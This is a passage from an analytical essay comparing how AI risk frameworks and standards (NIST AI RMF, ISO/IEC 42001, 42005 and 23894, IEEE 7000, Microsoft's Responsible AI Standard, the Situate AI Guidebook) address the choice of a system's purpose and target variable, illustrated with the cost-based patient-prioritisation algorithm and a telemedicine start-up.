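NIST also offers no formula for weighing the risks and benefits identified under Map. It acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off, such as one between predictive accuracy and interpretability, without showing how to resolve it. The resolution depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to reach it openly and in a way they can justify.

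### Who answers and who can object

NIST relies mainly on diverse teams to bring out unstated assumptions. It treats the way people think about a system's purpose as one possible source of human bias, and expects a diverse team to notice more of that bias. Govern 3.1 calls for such a team to inform decisions throughout a system's life, and Map 1.2 calls for people with varied disciplines, experience and demographic backgrounds to establish context. According to the Playbook, diverse teams share ideas about a system's purpose and function more openly, "making these implicit aspects more explicit". NIST attributes this to how the group behaves, not to what any member is presumed to believe.

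The Playbook adds that the team needs "the resources and independence to engage in critical inquiry". This is probably the most important condition, and the hardest for an outsider to check. A nurse on a design team may know that patients without cars miss appointments, but this knowledge won't change the target if the data scientists have a deadline and the nurse has no say.

Several other subcategories bring in people from outside the team. Govern 5 covers collecting their feedback and incorporating it after the organisation has "adjudicated" it. Measure 1.3 involves independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers, in regular assessments. It also includes consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that accepts more risk can consult fewer of the people who would bear it.

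For Map 5.2, the Playbook suggests identifying an internal or external team that is independent of design and development and can assess the system's benefits and harms. This comes close to a formal challenger, but NIST doesn't give the team power to reject a target or stop a project.

All of this is optional. An organisation can adopt Map 1.1 and leave out Map 1.2, or follow the Playbook's advice on documenting data and ignore its advice on proxies. NIST says this flexibility suits organisations with different needs and resources, and a small firm could hardly carry out every suggestion. The drawback is that two companies can both say they use the NIST framework when only one has questioned what its system predicts.

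### EPIC's stronger reading

Some readers interpret Map as requiring more than this. Fergusson (2023) wrote *Framing the Risk Management Framework* for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, to turn the Playbook's long lists into practical instructions. It groups the suggestions for Map under five recommendations. One is to resolve conflicts between a system's documented goals, uses, risks and impacts, and to switch to a solution without AI if that still looks more trustworthy afterwards.

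This is stronger than NIST's wording. NIST suggests that organisations consider alternatives and identify whether any would be more trustworthy, whereas Fergusson has them adopt the better one. Adopting it is a natural next step, but an organisation that didn't would still have done what NIST suggests. Fergusson's reading of Map as a recommendation to stop systems that exceed an organisation's maximum risk tolerance is better supported, because NIST suggests setting the maximum for that purpose.

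Fergusson puts the suggestions about latent incentives and clashes with societal values under conflicts to resolve, and those about constructs and proxy targets under documentation. The latter follows NIST's own wording, so even Fergusson, who wants Map to lead to decisions, treats the choice of target as something to write down.

### What changed from the August 2022 draft

NIST's second draft contained a stricter version of Map 1.1, under which organisations would list and document their assumptions about a system's purpose and use, and link them to testing and metrics. The final version differs on this and on several related points.

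| Subject | Second draft, August 2022 | AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions (Map 1.1) | Organisations list them and tie them to tests and metrics | Assumptions and "related" tests are separate entries in a list of considerations |
| Proxies (introduction to Map) | Broad perspectives help people understand the limits of "proxy development" | They help people understand the limits of "AI and ML processes" |
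| Need for AI (introduction to Map) | Organisations can compare AI with the status quo | They make an initial decision about need, with no mention of the status quo |
| Outside views (introduction to Map) | Map "necessitates" them | They improve Map, and the amount may vary with risk, team and policy |
| Diverse teams (Govern 3.1) | The team includes people from outside | The team is diverse, with no mention of outsiders |

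The change to Map 1.1 could matter in practice. Under the draft wording, the employer would have had to link the assumption that sales figures show who is good at the job to some kind of test, perhaps by comparing the figures with managers' ratings or customer complaints. Under the final wording, the employer can record the assumption in one place and the model's accuracy in another. NIST no longer says explicitly that the two should connect, though a careful reader might infer it from the word "related".

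The final text is stronger than the draft in some respects. It extends Map 1.1 to assumptions about risks and to a system's whole life. Under the final Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, whereas in the draft they only "considered" those decisions to be their responsibility. The Playbook's optional suggestions for Map 2.3 also keep some of the link between assumptions and tests that the final text dropped.

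The Berkeley researchers also objected to words such as "purpose" and "use" in the singular, because a system may have many uses and a team that considers only one could miss opportunities and risks. The final Map 1.1 refers to "purposes" and adds potential beneficial uses.

They also proposed adding a question to the Playbook's guidance on Map 1.1 about what perverse or harmful behaviour the chosen objective might encourage. Their example was social-media algorithms that learn to maximise engagement by showing people extremist content or disinformation. Such a system meets its stated objective, so a test against that objective won't reveal the problem. The current suggestions don't include this question. The nearest equivalent is the advice about objective functions and job interviews, which prompts a team to consider the effects of changing an objective but not what's wrong with the existing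 one.

### Systems with many purposes

The Berkeley objection has become more pressing with general-purpose models, which aren't built for one use. NIST addressed these models in its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, a supplement that suggests actions for systems that generate text, images and other content. For Map 1.1, it suggests that organisations identifying a system's purposes consider whether people will use it internally or externally, how broad the application is, whether anyone will fine-tune the model, and what data sources it will draw on. It also suggests assessing assumptions and limitations, among other things, with domain experts.

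These suggestions work best for an organisation that builds something specific on top of a general model. A bank that wants an assistant for its call centre can say who will use it and which documents it will draw on, and then ask whether shorter calls are a good sign that customers got help. The company that trained the underlying model has a harder time following them, because it can't describe every use in advance.

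### The draft of December 2026

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SP 2400-101), the successor to AI RMF 1.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't limit the framework to systems that surpass people. NIST's overview page for its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the new term as its title but keeps its original publication date.

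The revision appears modest. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), a report on the industrial security site ISSSource, the draft keeps the overall structure of four functions and 72 subcategories, and existing users won't need to change their activities much. NIST has aligned the functions more closely with the stages of a system's life and clarified organisations' roles. It has also added a focus on generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, and put more emphasis on using risk management to gain AI's benefits. The public can comment until 8 February 2027.

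Closer alignment with the system lifecycle could help with problem framing if it encourages teams to work through Map before they choose a target. That would partly answer the Avanade reviewer's objection. The emphasis on benefits could help or hinder framing. A team that has to name the benefit it expects may notice that its target has little to do with that benefit, but a team under pressure to deliver the benefit may be less willing to reconsider what to predict.

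The draft also responds to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The obvious candidates in version 1.0 are Govern 3, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2, which includes demographic diversity among the qualities of the people who establish context. The report by gHale doesn't cover what happened to either. The total is still 72 subcategories, but NIST could have reworded both parts without changing that number.

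The effect on design assumptions would depend on what NIST removed. If it removed only the demographic language from Map 1.2, the subcategory could still call for people from different disciplines, and a data scientist might still have to justify a target to a nurse or a sales manager. But it would do less to bring in people who know from their own lives why a patient might miss appointments or a borrower might have a thin credit file. If NIST removed the emphasis on varied teams altogether, it would need another way to bring out assumptions that nobody thinks to write down, and version 1.0 contains few alternatives.

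The Playbook may matter more than either subcategory because it contains nearly all of the specific advice on non-AI alternatives, latent incentives and proxy targets. NIST plans to update it after revising the framework, so the most useful guidance on framing could change a lot even if the framework barely changes.

### The cost-prediction algorithm under Map

If the developer of the cost-prediction algorithm and a hospital that bought it had both worked through Map, the developer could truthfully have stated the purpose under Map 1.1 as predicting cost, and the hospital as finding patients who needed extra care. Accurate predictions would validate the model for the first purpose but not the second, so someone would have had to compare the two descriptions to notice the mismatch. The Playbook's advice on proxy targets under Map 2.3 had the best chance of exposing the problem, because a team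 that followed it would have had to write down that cost was a proxy for need. A hospital that skipped that advice would have seen accurate predictions and no obvious reason for a no-go decision.

NIST puts the study by Obermeyer and colleagues under "Statistical balance" in its reading lists for both Map 1.1 and Map 2.3, even though the Map 1.1 list has a separate heading for "Problem formulation". A team that took the study as a lesson about balance might well have checked whether Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, which they did.

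## ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards

An organisation that uses the NIST framework assesses its own work. If it wants an outside check, it can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. This standard is also voluntary, but it sets firm requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The organisation still chooses its own goals and target variables, so it can be certified even if a system is badly framed, although the required impact assessment gives it a fair chance of noticing the problem.

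### What an auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to pursue a result such as good quality or information security. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists management system standards as one of four practical categories of AI standard. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause structure and much of its wording with the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI.

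Suppose the employer that ranks job applicants by predicted sales wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It first defines the scope, meaning which of its activities the management system covers. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, sets objectives, assesses risks and impacts, and keeps records. It must also audit itself at planned intervals and have its top managers review the results.

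A certification body then sends its own auditors. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition with the same text, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, which here are the standard's requirements. If the employer has no process for assessing risks, or has one that its staff ignore, the auditor records a nonconformity. The employer must then correct it and consider whether to remove the cause. Certifiers also return for surveillance audits.

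ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, written for the Standards Council of Canada, explains that the standard requires policies, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool". An auditor may think that sales figures are a poor measure of who is good at the job, but the standard does not require a target variable to be a good one.

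### How the three standards fit together

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly states what an organisation "shall" do, so auditors certify against it. Its two companions give recommendations, worded with "should", that organisations can use to work out how to comply.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds AI-specific advice where the drafters thought it necessary. The governing body, such as a board of directors, sets the organisation's objectives and risk appetite, then delegates identifying, assessing and treating risks to management. The people who assess risks therefore tend to be given the objectives, and may not see it as their job to question them.

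Some of the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 applies to problem framing. The standard recommends consulting diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, who can help define fairness criteria and identify what counts as bias. It also recommends examining how a system interacts with existing patterns in society that could lead to unequal outcomes. A health-care company that did this carefully would probably notice that some people have less access to doctors than others.

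The two standards define risk a little differently. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps ISO 31000's idea of a deviation from objectives, while ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to the "effect of uncertainty" and directs each organisation to adopt a version that suits its context. One option it mentions is from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A hospital could choose another version, but if it chose this one, it would have to count a sick patient's missed care as a risk even if its own objectives concerned only spending.

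The newest of the three is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025. An impact assessment under this standard considers how a system may affect individuals, groups and societies. The standard has separate headings for the system's purpose, intended uses and unintended uses, and its annexes explain how to combine the assessment with the other two standards.

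The final draft of *AI system impact assessment* (2025) advises organisations to keep documentation during design as well as deployment, and to consider a new assessment when the intended use, the users or the data change. Contributors can include labour representatives alongside research, marketing and legal staff. Organisations can use a short screening form and reserve the full assessment for systems they consider high-risk, provided they write down what "high-risk" means. This saves effort, but a harmful target will be examined in a full assessment only if it is first identified in the screening.

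The draft defines intended use as the "use for which an AI system is designed". This is sensible for telling use from misuse, but less helpful for judging whether the design serves the right goal, because whatever use the designers had in mind counts as intended.

### Required steps that touch on goals

ISO/IEC 42001 first addresses goals in clause 4, on organisational context, which requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The clause doesn't specify what this involves or require a written record of it. A note to the clause mentions the incentives attached to a system's purpose as something an organisation might look at, which is similar to NIST's advice on latent incentives.

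The same clause requires the organisation to identify relevant "interested parties", a term that includes anyone a decision can affect, such as job applicants, borrowers and patients. The organisation must determine what these people need or expect, and then decide which of those needs its management system will address. An employer could record that applicants expect a fair judgement of their ability, decide to address only their expectation of privacy, and still complete the step. A critic inside the company could then use that record to challenge the choice.

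The standard next requires "AI objectives" that are consistent with the organisation's AI policy and measurable where practicable. An annex gives 11 examples, including fairness, privacy, safety and robustness. Most are qualities that an organisation might want in all of its AI work, rather than goals for individual systems. None concerns whether a system predicts the right thing, though the list is not exhaustive and an organisation could add that. The preference for measurable objectives also raises the problem of proxies again, this time for qualities such as fairness.

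The organisation must identify risks that help or hinder it in achieving these objectives, then assess the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies. The assessment process must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. Here "valid" describes the risk assessment, so it gives an auditor little basis for demanding evidence that a model's target has construct validity.

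The required impact assessment is more promising. It must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account the technical and societal context. Because it covers intended use, it includes harm from a system that works as its designers planned, such as the harm caused by a bad target.

The organisation must document the result of the impact assessment and consider it in the risk assessment. Designated managers must approve both the plan for treating risks and any risk that remains, but no clause obliges them to change the target or stop the project. Assessments must take place at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change. The organisation decides the timing, so a team could choose its target, train its model and only then assess the impact.

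### Controls and guidance

The more specific material on system design is in two annexes. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for modifying risk, and an organisation may exclude any of them if it gives reasons. Acceptable reasons include a risk assessment that found the control unnecessary, or the absence of any outside rule that requires it. The organisation records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which an auditor can examine. A hospital that buys all its software might reasonably exclude the controls on development. It would still have to carry out an impact assessment, even if it excluded the related controls, because the main clauses require one.

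Annex B explains how to carry out each control. ISO labels it "normative", which usually marks binding text, but the annex describes its contents as guidance. An organisation must consider the guidance but doesn't have to follow it or explain why it hasn't. The table shows which level of obligation applies to each of the parts of the standard most relevant to framing.

| Subject | Required clauses | Controls (excludable with reasons) | Guidance (to consider) |
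|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consider each system's intended purpose | Use systems as intended | Raise concerns if correct use may harm people |
| Reasons for development | Nothing specific | Document requirements for new systems | Document the rationale and goals |
| Target variable | Nothing specific | Document how data is prepared | Record methods, such as labelling target variables |
| Assumptions | Nothing specific | Provide suitable technical documentation | Include assumptions about data and operation |
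| Effects on people | Assess consequences for individuals, groups and societies | Assess and document impacts over the system's life | Consult experts and users where necessary |

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to addressing framing directly where it advises organisations to document why they are developing a system. But its examples of reasons are a business case, a customer request and a government policy, so CarCorp could have written "dealers want better leads" without examining the framing further. The same guidance covers how the organisation can meet the system's data requirements, which might have helped CarCorp more by exposing the missing dealer data early.

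Target variables appear only in the guidance on preparing data, which lists labelling them alongside filling in missing entries and rescaling numbers. By that stage, someone has already chosen the target. A separate list of design choices includes the learning algorithm, the hardware and the interface, but not the choice of what to predict. The examples given of assumptions, the computing environment and the statistical distribution of the data, are similarly technical. A thoughtful team could add "spending reflects illness" as an assumption about data, but the examples wouldn't prompt it to do so.

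The rule on exclusions lets an organisation justify leaving out a control by saying that its risk assessment didn't call for it. If that assessment took the target as given, it would have found no risk in the target, and so no need for controls that might have led someone to re-examine it. An auditor can question a weak justification, but would need to suspect a problem first.

Other parts of the guidance are stronger. If a system can't meet its evaluation criteria, the organisation should reconsider its intended use or manage the deficiencies of that use. When setting performance criteria, it should consider how well existing methods without AI perform. One control calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. The guidance says this process should allow confidential or anonymous reports, protect people from reprisals and give qualified staff the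 power to investigate and resolve problems. A data scientist who thought a target was wrong could report it through this process, whereas CarCorp's staff are not known to have had a similar option.

### The cost-prediction algorithm in an audit

If the developer of the cost-prediction algorithm had applied for certification, an auditor would have wanted to see the intended purpose, the evaluation criteria and results, the data-quality records, the risk and impact assessments, and managers' approval of the remaining risk. The developer could have shown the auditor accurate cost predictions and well-kept insurance data. The standard would not have required the auditor to check whether cost was a good measure of need, or to compare it with a count of chronic conditions.

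The impact assessment would have given the auditor the best chance to object. An assessment that left out unequal access to care arguably fails to take account of the societal context, and an auditor with health-care experience could have said so. But the developer might have written that the score could miss some sick patients and that doctors would review the score, and its managers might have accepted the remaining risk. That would probably have been enough to conform, even though doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues corrected little of the problem.

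Under the guidance on intended use, a certified hospital that follows a product's instructions correctly but becomes concerned about the effects on people should tell the relevant staff and the supplier. The guidance on suppliers goes further and says the hospital should require corrective action from a supplier whose product has effects at odds with the hospital's own approach to responsible AI. Either step would have required someone at the hospital to notice that the sickest patients weren't getting the highest scores.

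### Why the standard stops at process

The main defence of ISO/IEC 42001 is that it has to apply to organisations of any size and type. Its examples of sectors include health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. The standard could hardly specify a good target variable for all of them, but it could require each organisation to assign responsibility, consider the effects on people and keep evidence of what it did. It also encourages organisations to combine it with sector standards, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices, where more specific requirements would belong.

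This is a good reason not to prescribe targets, but a weaker reason not to require organisations to justify the ones they choose. A hospital, a bank and an employer could all be required to record which other targets they considered and why they rejected them. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a written reason for every control that an organisation excludes. A similar requirement for the choice of target wouldn't need the standard's drafters or the auditor to know the right answer in advance.

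Defenders can also point out that the impact assessment covers more than the organisation's own risk. This is an advance on ISO 31000, because an employer has to find out how its hiring system affects applicants, whatever the employer's own objectives are.

Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI systems. They also point out that the planning stage of an assessment determines which impacts get emphasis, which stakeholders take part and how the organisation measures success. Planning therefore affects how much the assessment finds. If the plan defines success as accurate cost prediction, the assessment may concentrate on errors in predicting cost.

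A standard that starts from harm also leaves the organisation some discretion. A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. A provider under this draft would have less room to ignore harm to patients than one that measured risk against its own objectives, but it would still decide how much of that harm to accept.

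### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is still new, and its growth is easier to see in the number of certifiers than of certificates. *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025), an infographic by the certifier Global STD that draws on ISO's annual survey, reports 96,709 valid certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The infographic covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

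Sartoretto reported in September 2025 that the Standards Council of Canada had accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. A year later, Lagonsin reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026) that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers. Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, so the worldwide total is higher. European standards bodies have also adopted the text as a European standard, and SIST published the Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026.

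ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), came out in July 2025, after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI (2025), the British standards body, describes this as "a new certification market" that needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the areas where AI is particularly challenging for auditors. Competence matters for problem framing because an auditor who knows nothing about hiring or health care is unlikely to recognise a weak impact assessment of a bad target.

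Some companies obtained certificates before these rules existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 that covered four services, and reported a year later that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. One of those services is Amazon Bedrock, which customers use to build applications on AI models. A hospital that used Bedrock to build a tool for choosing patients would pick the tool's target itself, and Amazon's certificate would provide no evidence about whether the hospital had picked well.

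## Procedures that question a system's purpose first

A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without discussing whether it should build a particular system. *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020) addresses that decision. It is a one-page outline for a conference session, and NIST's Playbook includes it in a reading list. The outline raises the question of how developers can judge whether a task is morally acceptable and defend their answer to superiors. It also notes that an engineer who objects to a project usually has no say in whether it goes ahead.

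Three procedures are meant to settle what a system is for before anyone designs it. IEEE 7000 is an international standard for engineering teams, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a published internal rulebook, and the Situate AI Guidebook is a set of questions for US public agencies. All three question a system's purpose more closely than the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and any of them could plausibly have exposed the problem with predicting cost instead of illness. But none gives people outside the organisation a firm veto, and in the best-documented case, the procedure revealed a problem and the person in charge went ahead anyway.

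### Value-based engineering at a telemedicine start-up

The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000 in 2021 after five years of drafting, and ISO and the IEC have since adopted it. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Till Winkler, another member, call its underlying method value-based engineering. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) illustrates the method with the case of a telemedicine start-up.

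The start-up wanted patients to call a general practitioner by video, get a first diagnosis and then see a specialist. Its selling point was a database in which doctors rated one another, so that the start-up could refer patients to the best ones.

Value-based engineering begins with a rough description of the system's parts and users, where its data goes, and which outside suppliers it depends on. The start-up planned to buy video software and cloud storage. Both belonged in the description, because patients would blame the start-up if the cloud company leaked their records.

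The team then lists the people the system could affect, including those who will never use it. The start-up's list had 20 entries, among them students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who hadn't had time to earn good ratings. The method calls for representatives of these groups to take part, including some who are critical of the system.

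These representatives answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character if many people used it? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values at stake matter so much that you would want a universal law to protect them? (duty ethics)

Spiekermann and Winkler add a fourth question based on the philosophical tradition of the region where the system will run, because the other three come from Western philosophy.

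The start-up's business plan had mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The representatives came up with 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. The question about character produced the most original answers. Doctors who rated each other might become competitive or dishonest, for example, and patients might lie on a video call to get a sick note.

A "value expert", a new role that combines ethics with some knowledge of law and technology, spent several days sorting these answers into 14 core values. The expert mainly counted how often each value came up, although Spiekermann and Winkler warn that this can hide an important value that few people mention.

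The researchers then went through the 14 values with the chief executive to rank them. They recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the product a place where general practitioners and specialists helped each other with difficult cases. The chief executive preferred equality, meaning that any patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance.

Those priorities lead to different systems. A platform for doctors has to store and share patient records securely, while a referral service can keep very little data. CarCorp had faced a similar choice, between matching and classification, but made it based on the available data. Someone at the start-up laid out both options and gave reasons for each.

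The method then turns each value into requirements, with testable thresholds where possible. Equality depended on specialists' willingness to see uninsured patients, so the start-up needed to find some who would treat poorer people at an affordable price. None of the five example requirements for equality involved technology, though a design feature could also help, such as hiding a patient's insurance status from the doctor on the call. For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it and adds a safeguard. Requirements that involve health, safety or legal rights get a fuller risk assessment.

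The chief executive went ahead with the rating database. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which eventually declined to cooperate, and he then abandoned ratings altogether.

The procedure had identified the design assumption that later failed. Stakeholders had concluded that the service would improve patients' health only if it kept the support of the medical profession, and that mutual rating could create distrust among doctors. But the findings reached the chief executive a year into the project, and according to Spiekermann and Winkler, he did not want to hear them. Spiekermann and Winkler created the method and ran the case study, so they aren't neutral, but this account doesn't flatter them. They concluded that value-based engineering works best at the start of a project, or at a company in enough ethical trouble to rebuild its business.

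### Whose values, and at what cost

How people start looking for values affects which ones they find. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes an exercise in which students assessed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a standard list of ethical principles and decided privacy mattered most. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared more about getting help quickly and would share their location to get it.

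This is a good argument for talking to people before consulting a list. But the customers' answer can't be final, because privacy law applies whatever they prefer. Under IEEE 7000, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the values using seven criteria, including existing ethical guidelines, the organisation's own principles and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the result. Applying these criteria would probably move privacy back up the ranking.

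The method is less convincing when values conflict. Spiekermann and Winkler draw on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order. On this view, respect ranks above efficiency because respect is valuable in itself, while efficiency is valuable only as a means to something else. A doctor who dislikes being rated might agree, but a patient who has waited months for an appointment might reply that efficiency is what gets people treated. There is little in the theory to answer that patient. The method also encourages the value expert to trust their own judgement about which values are central, which gives the expert a lot of influence over the outcome.

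Spiekermann and Winkler require leaders to consider seriously whether to drop a product on ethical grounds. Executives make the decision, but Spiekermann and Winkler advise them not to force through a ranking that stakeholders reject. Executives sign the priorities they choose, and a "value register" links each requirement to a value and records who disagreed. Managers and auditors can use the register to reconstruct a decision. The public gets a short mission statement. Patients would have learned from it that the start-up cared about equality, but not that the stakeholders had doubts about the ratings.

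All this takes time that few software teams budget for. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that tried the method, estimated that it changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, but would "definitely use it again". Investors may be less keen on the method. The telemedicine start-up had a budget for five people and was considering selling patients' diagnosis data, which a serious commitment to privacy would have ruled out. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. This figure counts the harms people thought of and doesn't show how many a company went on to prevent.

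A more recent application involved an AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder of the consultancy msg Plaut says that workshops based on the standard helped identify risks early and build trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. She also says the standard lets a team critically examine a project's business model. She gives no example of a feature that the workshops changed or removed, so it is hard to tell how far the criticism went.

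### Microsoft's "fit for purpose" test

Value-based engineering grew out of an older research tradition called value sensitive design. Microsoft credits the same tradition for the structure its procedure uses to identify the people a system may affect, directly or indirectly. In June 2022, Microsoft (2022) publicly released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which applied to all of the company's AI systems.

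Under that version, a team completes an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product's vision and requirements. Designated reviewers must look at the assessment, and the team must get all required approvals before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, and when it adds an intended use or moves to a new release stage. These timing rules are much firmer than those in ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the timing to the organisation.

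One of the standard's goals is that systems should be "fit for purpose", meaning that they provide valid solutions to the problems they are designed to solve. The team must explain how well each model's inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for, and analyse the limitations. The standard thus requires teams to assess construct validity, whereas NIST mentions proxy targets only in optional advice. The table shows how a careful developer of the cost-prediction algorithm might have responded.

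| What Microsoft requires | A careful answer for the cost-prediction algorithm |
|---|---|
| How the system's use will solve the problem | Choosing patients by predicted cost will get extra care to those who need it most |
| How well the inputs represent their concepts | Insurance claims record illness that doctors treated and miss the rest |
| How well the output represents its concept | Cost understates need in patients who have trouble getting care |
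| Performance metrics and types of error | The share of very sick patients who get low scores, as well as errors in dollars |
| Evidence for each intended use | High scorers are the sickest patients, not just the most expensive |

The third answer would have been very hard to write without noticing the problem. Microsoft asks for evidence about each intended use, and hospitals used the score to choose patients. A less careful developer could have said that the output represented cost accurately, but that would not have been enough.

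If evidence doesn't support an intended use, or later refutes it, the standard requires the team to do one of three things: stop advertising that use and tell current customers, fix the gap, or discontinue the system. The team must also correct its documentation and publish the new version to customers. It could choose the mildest option each time, but it can't just record the problem and continue as before.

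Microsoft requires teams to report "sensitive uses" of AI to its Office of Responsible AI, which can lead to additional requirements. These are uses that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft gives software that prioritises access to health care as an example, so an algorithm like Impact Pro would have counted as a sensitive use.

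### The withdrawal of emotion inference

In June 2022 Microsoft also withdrew emotion inference from Face, its service for analysing images of faces. Software of this kind estimates whether a person is happy, angry or sad from their expression, which is a proxy for feeling much as an arrest is a proxy for crime. If a developer tests the software against labels that people gave to the same photos, a good result shows only that it recognises expressions such as smiles, and people also smile when they are embarrassed or being polite.

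Microsoft (2022) said that it would carefully analyse every AI system said to infer emotions, whether or not it uses faces, and that the fit-for-purpose goal now helped it assess validity at the outset. This commits the company to examining such systems but does not ban them. Microsoft described the case as one of several that had informed the standard.

The withdrawal is good evidence that a company can give up a feature because of what the feature is supposed to measure. It is weaker evidence for early review, since Microsoft was already offering the feature to customers. The feature was also only one part of a larger service, and a company might find it harder to reach the same conclusion about a product that brings in much of its revenue.

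### What Microsoft has reported since

Microsoft has since replaced the 2022 version. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rework the standard. The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for outside AI applications that it deploys. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post about the report, explains that core requirements always apply and that others cover particular scenarios, such as advanced cyber capabilities. Microsoft can update the scenario requirements as the technology changes.

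From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Nearly 30% of the sensitive uses were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences. That is a large number of reviews for a process that depends on expert judgement, but the figures don't measure how often a reviewer made a team change its target or give up a project.

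A test of purpose is hard to apply to general-purpose models. An image generator, for example, doesn't have one problem to solve, so there is no single concept to compare its output with. When Microsoft's teams mapped the risks of two models that generate images from text, they focused on violence, nudity and child safety, which are sensible concerns about the models' output. The test is easier to apply once a customer builds something specific, such as a tool that illustrates safety instructions, but by then much of the responsibility has passed to the customer.

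Microsoft itself decides whether to stop a project. Under the 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard, a reviewer could hold up development by withholding a required approval. Customers were entitled to documentation of a system's intended uses and the evidence for them, but none of the three requirements on impact assessments called for publishing the assessment. A patient or job applicant would therefore not have learned which alternatives a team had rejected.

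Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) argued that building trustworthy AI is "good for business". That is plausible for security or reliability, which customers will pay for. It is less obviously true when a system satisfies its buyer but harms someone else. For example, hospitals bought an algorithm that predicted cost accurately but harmed the patients it overlooked.

### Questions for public agencies

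Public agencies have less reason to chase sales, but they have also built systems that should have failed an early review. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a fraud detector for over two years before realising that it had falsely flagged more than 90% of its cases. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) trace many such failures to early choices about the problem and the design. They argue that most toolkits for responsible AI come too late to help, because they are written for use after someone has decided to build the system.

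The researchers developed their alternative with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups between November 2022 and June 2023. Seven were agency leaders, seven were developers or analysts, seven were frontline workers or social work students with field experience, and 11 were community advocates. Participants, a few of them in small groups, first came up with questions that an agency should discuss before going ahead with an AI tool. They saw earlier participants' suggestions only afterwards, so that these wouldn't steer them. The researchers merged the results into 132 questions.

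| Group | Number of questions | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists and that technology could help? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

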